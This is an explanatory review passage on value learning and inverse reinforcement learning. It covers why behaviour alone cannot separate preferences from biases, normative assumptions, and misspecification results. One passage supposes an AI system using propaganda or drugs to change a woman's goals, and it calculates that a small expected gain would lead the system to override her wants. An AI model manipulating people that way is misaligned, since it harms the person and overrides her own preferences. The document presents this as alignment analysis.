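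2. A program that outputs the policy needs only a short addition to output any of the degenerate pairs. For the greedy pair, the addition is "give 1 to what the policy does and 0 to everything else, and take the highest". So no degenerate pair is much more complex than the policy.

Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is a million bits long and each of these additions takes at most 100 bits. Then every compatible pair needs at least 999,900 bits, and each degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,100 bits.

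Simplicity is a poor guide to whether someone wants a thing or its opposite. Suppose a reward function and a planner, which turns reward functions into behaviour, together fit what a person does. An observer can reverse the reward function and use a planner that responds to any reward function as the first would respond to its opposite, and this new pair will predict the same behaviour. For example, a grandmaster's wins fit a desire to win combined with skilled play, but they also fit a desire to lose combined with consistently choosing moves that prevent it. The second explanation is at most a few symbols longer, since it only adds the reversals.

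These results show that the pairs are close in length, but not which is shorter. The difference matters because, under the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a gap of even 100 bits would make one explanation about 10^30 times less probable than another. For a reversed pair, the gap could favour either version, since a programmer can describe the translator's rewards as costs, with a planner that seeks the lowest total, in about as many symbols as before. To show that simplicity favours the degenerate pairs over a sensible one, Armstrong and Mindermann need the further claim that any pair people would accept as reasonable is considerably longer than the shortest.

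They give three arguments for this claim but don't prove it. One is that human biases are complicated. In an experiment by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair must specify the size of this effect for every person and product. But the policy already contains much of this information, because it specifies what each person would pay after seeing any given number.

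The more important argument is that even someone who knows an agent's whole policy must make many choices about what to call a bias, and people make these choices differently. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries in which many people violate expected utility theory. The respondents disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The remaining argument is that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for separating preferences from biases. Armstrong and Mindermann call this indicative but not a proof.

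| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner | Proved |
| Every policy risks at least half the largest possible regret | Proved, by Everitt and colleagues |
| The degenerate pairs are among the simplest compatible pairs | Proved, for languages in which a few basic operations are short |
| Reversing both the planner and the rewards adds little complexity | Proved, for the same languages |
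| The results still hold if running time counts as complexity | Proof sketched |
| A reasonable pair is well above the minimum complexity | Argued, and stated as a conjecture |

### Other measures of simplicity

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Someone could invent a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair needs a very long description. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few operations be short, such as applying a planner to a reward function or reversing both. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. A language with short words for common human wants and biases might well lead the observer to the right answer, but its designer would have to know what people want and which of their habits are biases.

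A critic might also count how long a program takes to run. The greedy planner seems inefficient because it checks the reward for every action, and each check runs the whole policy. With 1,000 actions, it runs the policy 1,000 times. One common measure adds only the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so the repeated runs add about 10 bits. A stricter measure adds the running time itself. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the planner could read the program that computes the rewards, detect that it rewards whatever the policy does, and run the policy once. The indifferent planner doesn't need this shortcut because it doesn't use the rewards.

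Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate pairs but not mixtures of them. For example, the translator's planner could ignore rewards when she is tired and be greedy when she is rested.

A comment headed *It is perfectly valid for programmers to use their own assumptions* proposes assuming that human values are simple and that people are quite good at fulfilling them. These assumptions exclude the anti-greedy pair, because its planner always gets the lowest reward, and they may exclude the greedy pair, because its reward function is as complex as the policy. But no reward function is simpler than one that is zero everywhere, and anything a person does fulfils it perfectly, so the programmer must also assume that people want something. These assumptions may be excellent, but they concern how wants relate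 to actions, and the observer cannot infer them from the policy.

Armstrong admits in *Bias in rationality is much worse than noise* that most radically sceptical arguments don't matter in practice. He thinks this one does, because an AI system that serves people needs to get their preferences right, and because favouring simpler explanations doesn't resolve it as it usually resolves such arguments.

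### Speech and brains

Asking the translator what she wants does not separate her preferences from her mistakes, because her answer is also behaviour and so belongs to her policy. The greedy pair fits her answer by giving her a reward of 1 for saying whatever she says. The reversed pair also fits, if she wants the opposite of what she says and is as bad at stating her preferences as she is at everything else.

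Speech weakens the claim that a reasonable pair must be complex, because a person's complete policy includes what she would say in a long interview about her aims and weaknesses. A short program might therefore produce a reasonable pair from the policy by looking up her answers and accepting them. Armstrong and Mindermann object that people's accounts of their own values change with details as small as the order of the questions, so the program would have to specify the interview. They don't estimate how many bits this would take. If it took only a few, the reasonable pair would be nearly as simple as the degenerate ones, but the observer would still need a reason to choose it.

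Evidence about the brain can add information that behaviour lacks, because people with the same policy can have different brains. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker. A woman holds a full house, and only an opponent with the two remaining tens would beat her. Her opponent has been betting as if he has them, but she calls. She may want the money and believe, from the odds, that he doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and believe, from his manner, that he does. Both explanations fit the call, even though their reward functions are exact opposites in this hand.

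If the poker player were a computer program, an observer could read her code to infer what she wants. The code might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above a half, which suggests that she wants money. Or it might estimate that chance from her opponent's behaviour and call if it is below a half, which suggests that she wants him. But this works only if a variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents that chance, and a brain has no labels. Watching her play other hands, such as one in which she knew his cards, would also help in practice, though Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we already make many assumptions when we interpret other people's behaviour.

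According to a discussion under *Figuring out what Alice wants*, looking inside the algorithm avoids the theorem, because two algorithms with the same policy can then have different preferences. The method still requires an assumption about which internal states count as preferences. Steven Byrnes made a similar point in a comment to Armstrong, guessing that even a perfect model of the brain would not help without a function that takes the model and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases.

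### The information argument

Armstrong later proposed a shorter version of the argument in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*. A person's preferences and biases together contain more information than her behaviour or even her whole policy. An observer who knows only her policy therefore needs other information to infer her preferences and biases.

*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) describes a person bidding for chocolate at an auction where her best strategy is to bid what the chocolate is worth to her. She values her favourite kind, milk or dark, at €40 and the other at €30. She may also be prone to anchoring, meaning that an irrelevant number affects her bid. Suppose the auctioneer mentions a high number before selling milk chocolate and a low one before selling dark, and that anchoring moves a bid by €10 towards the number mentioned.

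| Favourite | Anchoring? | Bid for milk | Bid for dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | No | €40 | €30 |
| Milk | Yes | €50 | €20 |
| Dark | No | €30 | €40 |
| Dark | Yes | €40 | €30 |

The four combinations of preference and bias produce only three patterns of bids. If she bids €40 for milk and €30 for dark, the observer can't tell which kind she prefers. The auctioneer could test whether the numbers influence her by swapping them and seeing whether her bids change. But a change would not prove that the influence is a bias, because she might enjoy bidding close to the number she has just heard. To reject that explanation, the observer must assume that the number has no bearing on what the chocolate is worth to her.

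One commenter on the post objected that human behaviour contains a great deal of information, even if much of it has nothing to do with preferences. Another replied that "humans are always fully rational" explains all of it and is simpler than any explanation that includes biases. So a fuller record of behaviour will not favour an explanation with biases over one without them. But the claim that preferences and biases contain more information than the policy is essentially Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture, so the shorter argument clarifies the conjecture but does not prove it.

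Armstrong suggests that an AI system that understands human concepts might need very little extra information, perhaps only an instruction to treat a particular collection of psychology research as roughly true. When a reader asked whether this would lead to the right assumptions, the answer was that it would not, but that it should come much closer than other approaches. Psychologists who call anchoring a bias have already decided that the anchoring number shouldn't matter, so their research can supply that judgement along with the data.

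### Explaining every choice as rational

Some economists defend the idea that people always do what they want. When someone proposes a model of consumers who make mistakes, critics often respond that a standard model could produce the same behaviour. Spiegler (2011), in *'But Can't We Get the Same Thing with a Standard Model?'*, argues that this response is too easy. Using a model of a market with boundedly rational consumers, he shows that even when a standard model seems at first to produce the same behaviour, it tends to bring unwarranted "extra baggage". He wants economists to demand more of such explanations.

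Viktor buys cornflakes three times in four because they are at eye level. An economist could say that he enjoys taking things from that shelf, but this explanation fails if he is unwilling to pay a little more for goods on it and doesn't mind when the shop moves his cereal.

This objection works against an ordinary rational explanation, which makes predictions beyond the choices it was built to fit, but not against the greedy pair. In the greedy pair, Viktor's reward is 1 for whatever he would do in each situation, including one in which the shop raises its prices, so its predictions about him are never false. Its drawback is that it implies he has never made a mistake, which none of his purchases can refute.

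Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the same gap between predicting what a person does and knowing what she wants in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). In his "easy" problem, the observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. Christiano considered this problem wide open.

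Christiano argues that an accurate model of an expert is enough if an AI system only has to match the expert. To do better, the system must know which parts of the expert's behaviour to keep and which to discard as mistakes. Even a perfectly accurate model only lets it copy the expert, mistakes included. Christiano therefore calls the model of the expert's errors "the main affair". Machine learning usually improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but this doesn't show which behaviour is a mistake.

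Christiano doubts that describing human errors would be any easier than describing human behaviour completely. He says the most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone means by a person's preferences. He grants that simple models of error work in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people come close to behaving rationally, but he expects trouble with tasks such as designing a city or running a company.

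*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* similarly distinguishes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" from a "preference stance". In the intentional stance, we treat something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict what it will do. In the preference stance, we try to find out what a person prefers so that we can satisfy those preferences. The indifferent pair would be fine for prediction, but it is useless for helping the person get what they prefer.

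### The principle of charity

Philosophers of language faced a similar problem before machine learning researchers did. Suppose a stranger sees a leopard and shouts a word. The word may mean "leopard", or it may mean "lion" and he has mistaken the animal. What he says depends on both what he believes and what his words mean, just as a choice depends on both a reward function and a planner. Donald Davidson proposed interpreting the stranger as mostly right by our own standards, as "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", an approach known as the principle of charity. Even so, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the thesis of indeterminacy implies that there is never a uniquely correct way to determine what someone means and believes.

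In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) asks the broader question of how all the physical facts about a man called Karl determine what he believes, desires and means. He proposes six principles that an answer must satisfy. Four deal with language, and the other two can be applied directly to the degenerate pairs.

The rationalization principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. His action should have the highest expected utility of all his options, or tie for it. This excludes the anti-greedy and reversed pairs, because someone who always gets the least of what he wants has no good reason for his actions. It allows the greedy pair, under which he always chooses the best option, and the indifferent pair, under which all his options tie at zero.

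Lewis's principle of charity excludes both of these. In its crude form, it requires Karl to desire what we desire. Lewis prefers a version that allows for differences in circumstances. It requires some shared set of basic values that would lead approximately to our desires given our beliefs, and approximately to Karl's desires given his beliefs. The word "approximately" allows for differences in upbringing, so Karl may have learned to like raw eel. But the principle still excludes both cases, because nobody's basic values are to do whatever he happens to do, or to want nothing.

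A critic could object that charity makes our own values the standard for everyone. Lewis anticipates this and asks whether we should instead go by an opinion we don't hold. That is a fair reply when the alternative is no standard at all, but an interpreter who finds eel disgusting and allows too little for Karl's upbringing will still conclude that he orders it by mistake.

Lewis derives the principles' authority from the common-sense theory of persons, which he thinks defines what beliefs and desires are. On this view, the reversed pair is impossible rather than merely unlikely, because nothing that violates the principles so badly could count as Karl's desires. If someone proved that the principles found so far allowed two perfect solutions that differed in Karl's beliefs or desires, Lewis would conclude that some principles were still missing. He could accept Armstrong and Mindermann's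 theorem, since their observer starts with none of the principles. Engineers who build an AI system to learn preferences would still have to put the principles into it.

The principles rule out bizarre explanations better than ordinary ones. Lewis accepts that sometimes no solution satisfies all the principles perfectly, and that different compromises are then equally good. One of his examples is the confused desires of a compulsive thief. The woman who smokes every day may be another. If we say she enjoys smoking, we can explain why she smokes but not why she tries to quit, and if we say she wants to quit, the reverse is true. In his 1983 *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis added that he had posed his problem too individualistically, as if Karl were unique. So evidence about other people like Karl, or about other smokers, may also count.

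### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredient a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about the planner or the reward function that an observer cannot deduce from behaviour. It tells him what to count as a preference and what to count as a mistake. Some examples are:

- a professional chess player is trying to win;
- a dollar is worth the same to a bettor whether the coin lands heads or tails;
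- a number read out before an auction doesn't change what the chocolate is worth;
- a smoker's calm statement that she wants to quit is better evidence of her preference than the cigarette she lights an hour later;
- a purchase made under the influence of a manipulative advertisement doesn't show that the buyer likes the product.

An observer can test one of these assumptions if he accepts others. For example, he could ask the chess player whether she was trying to win, if he assumed she would answer honestly. But he can't test all of them at once using behaviour alone.

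People make such assumptions all the time without noticing. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* acknowledges that what others want is usually obvious to most people. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. These shared assumptions explain why nobody seriously thinks the translator wants to avoid everything she does. Programmers can also add assumptions without realising it. *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning* warns that when programmers correct an "error" in a system that learns values, they are often adding their own preferences.

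Assumptions about manipulation matter most when the observer can also influence the person. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI system that could use propaganda or drugs to make a woman pursue a different goal perfectly. Her behaviour afterwards could mean either that she is still rational and wants the new goal in her new situation, or that her preferences are unchanged and the system has overridden them.

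A system that assigns even a small probability to the first explanation may have a reason to manipulate her. Suppose that, left alone, she would score 0.5 on her original reward function. The system could make her pursue something so easy that she would score 1 if she really wanted it, and 0.45 on her original function if she did not. If the system assigns a 10 per cent probability to her really wanting it, the expected value of manipulating her is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.45, or 0.505. It would therefore override her wants for an expected gain of 0.005, unless its designers had built in the assumption that wants produced in this way are not her own.

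## What happens when the model of the chooser is wrong

No model of the chooser is exactly right. Researchers can detect differences between human data and data simulated under the usual models. Observers therefore need to know how wrong their model can be before it misleads them.

### Harmless and harmful errors

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for an observer with unlimited data. Let f be his model, which turns a reward function into a policy, and let g be the way the person really gets from her rewards to her policy. If her reward function is R, he sees the policy g(R) and looks for a reward function R′ that would produce it under his model:

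f(R′) = g(R).

His model counts as robust to his mistake if every R′ that solves this equation is close enough to R, he would get a close enough answer if the model were correct, and she never behaves in a way the model rules out.

How close R′ must be to R depends on what the observer will do with R′. If he only wants to choose the best policy for her, R′ and R need to have the same best policies. If the best policy might not be available, R′ and R need to rank all policies in the same order.

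| Observer's model | Errors it tolerates if only the best policies must match | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking must match |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | None | None |
| Softmax choice that values each action as if she will choose perfectly afterwards | Any, if she sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong scale only |
| Softmax choice with the soft Bellman equation | Some, but they have no simple description | A wrong scale only |

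A wrong scale is harmless because it multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same number. Other errors can matter even when the observer identifies the best option. Suppose tea is worth 2 to Anna, coffee 1 and juice 0. She takes tea 60 per cent of the time, but she takes juice 25 per cent of the time and coffee only 15 per cent, because the juice is nearer the door. An observer who assumes softmax choice will correctly infer that she likes tea best, but will wrongly rank juice above coffee. This mistake matters only when tea is unavailable. Viktor usually takes the worse cereal because of the shelf it is on, so the observer gets even his best option wrong.

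The table assumes that the observer knows how actions change the person's situation and how much she discounts later rewards. If he is wrong about either, none of the three models guarantees that he will find her best policies. In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected that he would still find similar policies if he was only slightly wrong, but their later work does not guarantee this.

### How a small error can grow

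Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between reward functions after removing differences that cannot affect how they rank policies and rescaling them to the same size. The distance is 0 when two functions rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite ways. They prove that if the observer's discount factor is even slightly wrong, the standard models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true reward functions, which they consider very large.

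Suppose, for example, that each evening counts 0.9 times as much to the translator as the one before, but the observer assumes 0.89. He may infer a reward function that includes a bonus of 890 whenever her choice leaves her rested for the next evening, and a penalty of 1,000 whenever she starts an evening rested. The two cancel out under his discount factor, so his model still fits her behaviour.

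Now he learns the right discount factor and uses the rewards he inferred to advise her. Tomorrow's penalty counts as 900 today instead of 890, so being rested tomorrow seems to leave her 10 worse off. She gets only 4 from translating when rested, so he advises her never to sleep. Keeping his original discount factor could also lead him to give bad advice, because her true rewards might include large amounts that cancel at 0.9 but not at 0.89.

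The example depends on rewards of about 1,000 for someone whose real rewards are never more than 4. The problem disappears if the observer assumes that sleeping is worth 0 to her and that she makes softmax choices with a scale of 1. He infers that translating is worth 3.98 when she is rested and 0.98 when she is tired, instead of the true 4 and 1. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions may help, but the true reward function must be among those the observer allows.

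An error about the effects of actions can do similar damage. An observer who thinks a coin is fair can add 1,000 to a gambler's reward for heads and subtract 1,000 from her reward for tails without changing his predictions of her choices. If the coin really lands heads 51 per cent of the time, these changes overstate the value of each bet to her by 20.

Even with the right model, the observer may go wrong by measuring the policy imprecisely. If Anna takes tea rather than coffee 50.2 per cent of the time, softmax choice implies that she prefers tea, but at 49.8 per cent it implies that she prefers coffee. The two reward functions are at the maximum distance of 1, although the policies hardly differ. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which the policy changes smoothly with the rewards has this weakness. The mistake matters little if Anna's choices are evenly split because she hardly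 cares what she drinks, but it may matter a lot if she cares a lot and chooses carelessly. The distance is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on the size of the rewards.

### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful, although they start with a result that looks just as bad. Suppose a man can set a dial anywhere from 0 to 1, and an observer wants to know whether he likes low settings or high ones. He likes low ones, but he is a billion times as likely as the observer's model predicts to choose a setting in the top trillionth of the dial. He would still choose one of those settings less than once in 1,000 tries, so the model is almost right. But if the observer sees only one setting and it falls in that range, the observer will conclude that the man likes high settings.

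When actions vary continuously, such a quirk is possible for any model and any set of observations. Hong and colleagues think it unlikely in practice, because it would have to occur at exactly the actions the observer happened to see.

They prove that large errors of this kind cannot occur, on average, under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it says that as the reward for something rises, an action that has become less attractive never becomes more attractive again. Then

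expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average divergence.

The divergence measures how far the assumed choice probabilities are from the real ones, and is 0 when they match. The average is over the situations the person meets. The constant c is larger when the condition holds more strongly. A better model then gives a better guarantee about the inferred rewards.

The condition can fail even in simple problems. Suppose a woman can walk up, where she can reach a prize worth θ or one worth 10 − θ, or walk down, where she can reach a prize worth 6. Walking up is best if θ is below 4 or above 6. An observer who sees her walk up can't tell whether θ is low or high, and a slightly wrong model of her could lead him to conclude that it is low when it is high, or the reverse.

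The guarantee can also be very loose. Hong and colleagues give a formula for the largest possible divergence when the assumed discount factor is wrong. With the translator's two actions, rewards of up to 4, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the formula gives a maximum of 14.5, while the actual divergence is below 0.0001.

Their result doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's, because Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best. That assumption excludes the observer's bonus of 890 for the translator. Skalse and Abate object that it fails in most real cases, and that nobody has shown log-concavity to be typical. They also object to measuring error by squared distance. Multiplying every reward by 100 can produce a huge distance without changing how policies rank, and two reward functions with very small values can be close together but rank policies in opposite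 orders.

### Ten people landing a spacecraft

Hong and colleagues tested their more hopeful result in simulations and with people. In one simulation, a walker crossed a grid of 32 squares towards a goal of unknown value. It could stop at a nearer square worth 1 and had to avoid lava. Each move had a 30 per cent chance of going in a direction the walker had not chosen. Some walkers underestimated this chance, and others gave too little weight to later rewards. The observer assumed that they did neither. As the walkers' biases grew, so did the error in the inferred value of the goal, but it grew less than proportionally to the divergence between the observer's model and the walkers' behaviour.

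Ten people played Lunar Lander, a computer game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate their play, then tested how well an observer could infer the pad's position by watching the program. They gave the observer a series of models of how the program played, ranging from one that assumed near-perfect play to one that matched the program exactly. The estimates of the pad's position became more accurate as the model improved, and no small error in the model produced a terrible estimate.

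This is encouraging evidence, but the test was easy. The observer had to infer only one number, and everyone was trying to land on the pad. The data he analysed came from a program that combined the play of all ten people. His model also improved by moving directly towards the right answer. In practice, a researcher may correct one mistake in a model while leaving another, which could make the inferred preferences worse.

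### Learning the flaws from data

A natural response to an inaccurate model of the chooser is to let a program learn how people choose. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, when most programs assumed perfect or softmax choice. They trained a neural network to turn rewards into a policy, as a planner does, then worked backwards through it to infer rewards from behaviour.

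Behaviour alone can't separate a planner from a reward function, so one group of researchers assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. One version of their program also learned from tasks for which the person's rewards were known. The other version relied on the assumption that people are close to perfect. It started with a network trained on perfect choices, then adjusted both the network and the rewards to fit the data.

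They tested both versions on 12 kinds of simulated people moving around grids of 196 squares, seven of which carried rewards. Each program received 8,000 demonstrations. The table gives the reward that a perfect planner would earn by following the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the most it could earn.

| Simulated person | Network assumes perfect choice | Network assumes softmax choice | Network learns from known rewards | Network starts from perfect choice and adjusts | Exact calculation assumes near-perfect choice |
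|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive about temptation | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Naive and noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Overconfident and noisy | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

On average, learning how people plan worked better than assuming the wrong model. But the neural network planned only approximately, which hurt its performance a lot. For all six kinds of people who chose without noise, the exact calculation did better than the network that learned from known rewards, even though five of the six were biased. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Their results support this for people who chose without noise, but the exact calculation did very badly with some people whose choices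 were noisy.

Another result shows that better predictions don't guarantee better inferred rewards. Without the initial training on perfect choices, acting on the inferred rewards earned only 2.6 per cent of the maximum. But for the perfect simulated person, this version predicted 72 per cent of actions on new grids, compared with 64 per cent for the version with the initial training. The planner and rewards it had learned reproduced the behaviour well together, even though the rewards were useless on their own.

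Shah and colleagues tested their method only on simulated people, and their main assumption, that a person's biases stay the same from one task to the next, may be false. Some later programs learn only one part of how people plan. One from 2026, for example, learned how far ahead people looked in two computer games.

### How a known bias can help

An observer who knows a person's bias may learn more from her than from someone who chooses perfectly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, illustrate this with a choice near a dangerous hole. Suppose a woman could walk up to one prize or down to another. One is worth 4 to her and the other 1, but the observer doesn't know which is which. On either path she has a one-in-two chance of falling into the hole, in which case she would lose 10.

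If she knows the odds, she will walk away, because even the better prize has an expected value of 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −3. She would walk away whichever prize she preferred, so the observer learns nothing about her preference. An optimist who thinks the chance of falling is only one in ten expects to gain 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6 from going for the better prize and to lose 0.1 from going for the other. She therefore goes for the better prize, and her choice shows the observer which one she prefers.

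The observer benefits only if he knows about her optimism. If he assumes that she knows the odds, he must conclude that the prize is worth more than 10 to her, since nothing less would justify the risk. The benefit also depends on the kind of bias, because a pessimist who overestimated the danger would walk away from both prizes, just as a perfect chooser would.

### Rival models and known pay-offs

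Researchers can compare models of the chooser directly if they already know what people want. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (Noti, 2021) does this with data from an earlier experiment, in which people repeatedly played games for pay-offs that the experimenters had set. Noti hid one pay-off at a time, estimated it from the players' behaviour, and compared the estimate with the true value.

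The traditional method assumes a Nash equilibrium, a pattern of play in which no player could gain by changing only her own strategy. Suppose Rosa plays up or down, and her opponent plays left half the time and right half the time. Down always pays Rosa 6. Up pays her 2 against right and an unknown amount x against left. If she plays both up and down in equilibrium, they must pay the same on average:

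0.5 × x + 0.5 × 2 = 6, so x = 10.

This estimate would be 10 however often Rosa played up, but under softmax choice the estimate depends on how often she does. If she plays up 73 per cent of the time and her scale is 1.05, the value Noti used, up must pay about 0.95 more on average than down, so x is about 11.9.

Noti compared six models on 12 two-player games in which each player had two actions. Each of 108 groups of eight people played one game for 200 rounds. The pay-offs ranged from 0 to 22. The typical error in the table is the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight.

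| Model | What it assumes about a player | Typical error | Estimates within 3 of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal regret | She favours actions that leave her with less regret | 2.32 | 81% |
| Action sampling | She plays the best reply to 12 remembered moves by others | 2.39 | 85% |
| Payoff sampling | She compares six remembered pay-offs from each action | 2.59 | 85% |
| Impulse balance | She shifts towards actions that would have paid more, and losses count double | 2.81 | 82% |
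| Quantal response | She makes softmax choices and allows for others' mistakes | 2.82 | 83% |
| Nash equilibrium | She plays a best reply to the others' strategies | 3.41 | 69% |

Regret here means how much more a player would have earned by always taking the same action. All five alternatives were more accurate than Nash equilibrium, so a better account of behaviour led to better estimates of players' preferences. The ranking of the five is less certain. Quantal regret had the smallest typical error, but its lead was statistically significant only over impulse balance. The other four were close to the truth more often than quantal regret but also made more large errors.

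These four also had an advantage that an ordinary observer would lack, because their settings, such as the scale of 1.05 and the memory of 12 moves, were those that best fitted the same experiment when researchers knew all the pay-offs. Noti's method also required knowing every pay-off in the game except one.

The comparison of all six models covered only these small games. Noti cites an earlier auction experiment in which quantal regret also gave more accurate estimates than Nash equilibrium. In ordinary auctions, researchers don't know what the goods are worth to the bidders, so they can't check their estimates against the true values.

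### Keeping every reward function that fits

An observer can also avoid saying exactly how people make mistakes and assume only a limit on how much their mistakes cost them. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, take this approach. They keep every reward function under which each person falls short of the best possible result by no more than her limit:

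best possible reward − reward she gets ≤ her limit.

Suppose two drivers, Dan and Eva, deliver for the same firm. An observer wants to know how much the firm values each of three roads. The values are never negative and add up to 1. Dan splits his trips evenly between the north and middle roads, and Eva splits hers evenly between the middle and south roads. The firm tells the observer that neither driver loses more than 0.1 per trip on average compared with always taking the best road.

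Based on Dan's trips alone, the north road could be worth as much as 0.6. The middle road would then be worth 0.4, and Dan's average of 0.5 would be 0.1 below the best road. Adding Eva's trips lowers the maximum for the north road to 0.4, because she never uses it and would lose more than 0.1 a trip if it were worth more than that. The middle road could still be worth up to 0.47.

Adding a person to the data can shrink the set of possible reward functions but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that the set can approach the right one even if nobody in the data is close to perfect, as long as people's behaviour covers enough of the alternatives. They also construct cases in which their method's error can be made as small as they like, while methods based on softmax choice or on ranking the people from best to worst keep a fixed error. They report that their method did better than such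 methods on a grid and in training a language model.

The set usually contains unhelpful answers too. For example, Dan's and Eva's trips are consistent with all three roads being equally good, since neither driver would then lose anything. An observer who needs one answer must add another rule for choosing it.

The observer must also get the limits right. If the true values of the roads are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 from north to south, Eva loses 0.25 a trip. With a limit of 0.1, he would rule out the true values, and more trips of the same kind could not bring them back. A higher limit would avoid this, but he would learn less. Either way, he has to know something about how badly people do by their own standards before he knows those standards.

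### Asking about what people neglect

Some errors are easier to correct by asking the person. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe someone teaching a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to think about it.

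Their model gives each feature of the task its own level of attention:

probability of a movement is proportional to exp(sum of attention × importance × amount of each feature).

If the distance from the laptop has an importance of 2 and she gives it an attention of 0.1, their product is 0.2. The product is also 0.2 if the importance is 0.2 and the attention is 1. The robot would see the same movements in both cases, but in the first case she would be much more upset if it spilled coffee on the laptop. The usual model assumes equal attention to everything, so the robot would conclude that she cares little about the laptop.

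Merker and colleagues' program looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, because people tend to keep a feature steady when they are paying attention to it. It judges the amount of variation by comparing it with simulations in which a robot either pursues or ignores that feature. A language model helps narrow the list to features that people are likely to care about. The robot then tells the person which feature it is uncertain about, such as the distance from the laptop, and asks her to demonstrate the task again with that feature in mind. When it learns from the new demonstrations, it gives more weight to what they show about that feature.

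The researchers tested the method in simulation and with people teaching a real robot arm. They report that it recovered rewards significantly better than asking about random features or collecting more demonstrations. People also gave more informative demonstrations after an explanation than after only watching the robot.

The method can still miss a feature. If the laptop is always at the far end of the table, her distance from it may hardly vary, and the robot may wrongly conclude that she was paying attention to it. Asking can also introduce an error. Someone who doesn't care about the laptop might keep well away from it in the next demonstration simply because the robot mentioned it.

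## Whether imperfectly rational people have preferences to recover

A robot that asks someone about the laptop on her table can learn what she prefers only if she has a preference about it. She may never have thought about the laptop, and may make up her mind only because the robot asked. The methods for recovering preferences assume that a person has a ranking of her options underneath her mistakes. That assumption rests on three premises:

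1. People sometimes choose differently from how they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited powers of reasoning and complete self-control.
2. Without those limits, a person would have a complete and transitive ranking of her options, and the way someone presented the options would not affect it.
3. That ranking already belongs to her, and it is the right standard for judging what she actually chooses.

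If all three are true, a choice that goes against the ranking is a mistake, and an observer who removes the mistakes will uncover the ranking.

### The case for purifying preferences

The philosopher Daniel Hausman called this method "preference purification" in a 2012 book on preference and welfare in economics. On his definition, Jill prefers x to y if she ranks x above y after considering everything she thinks affects how much she values them. Such a preference is more like a judgement than a feeling, so it can be mistaken. It may rest on a false belief, or on a flaw such as overconfidence, inattention or addiction. Hausman advises economists to reduce the influence of such flaws before they treat preferences as a guide to people's welfare. He thinks that getting what one prefers is usually good evidence of being well off, but not the same thing.

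Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein apply a similar standard to public policy. They recommend "nudges", changes in how options are presented that steer people without removing any option. They want nudges to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". As Infante and colleagues explain, Thaler and Sunstein call a decision bad if the person would not have made it with the attention, information, reasoning and self-control listed in the first premise.

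In some cases it is plainly sensible to assume that people have preferences their choices fail to reflect. Energy suppliers in some markets sell the same product at different prices, and when the tariffs are complicated, customers often fail to pick the cheapest, though they would clearly rather pay less. Infante and colleagues accept this example, but they point out that the tariffs can be ranked by price alone, without knowing anything about the customer's mind. There is no comparable way to rank an apple against a slice of cake.

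### A perfect reasoner in the cafeteria

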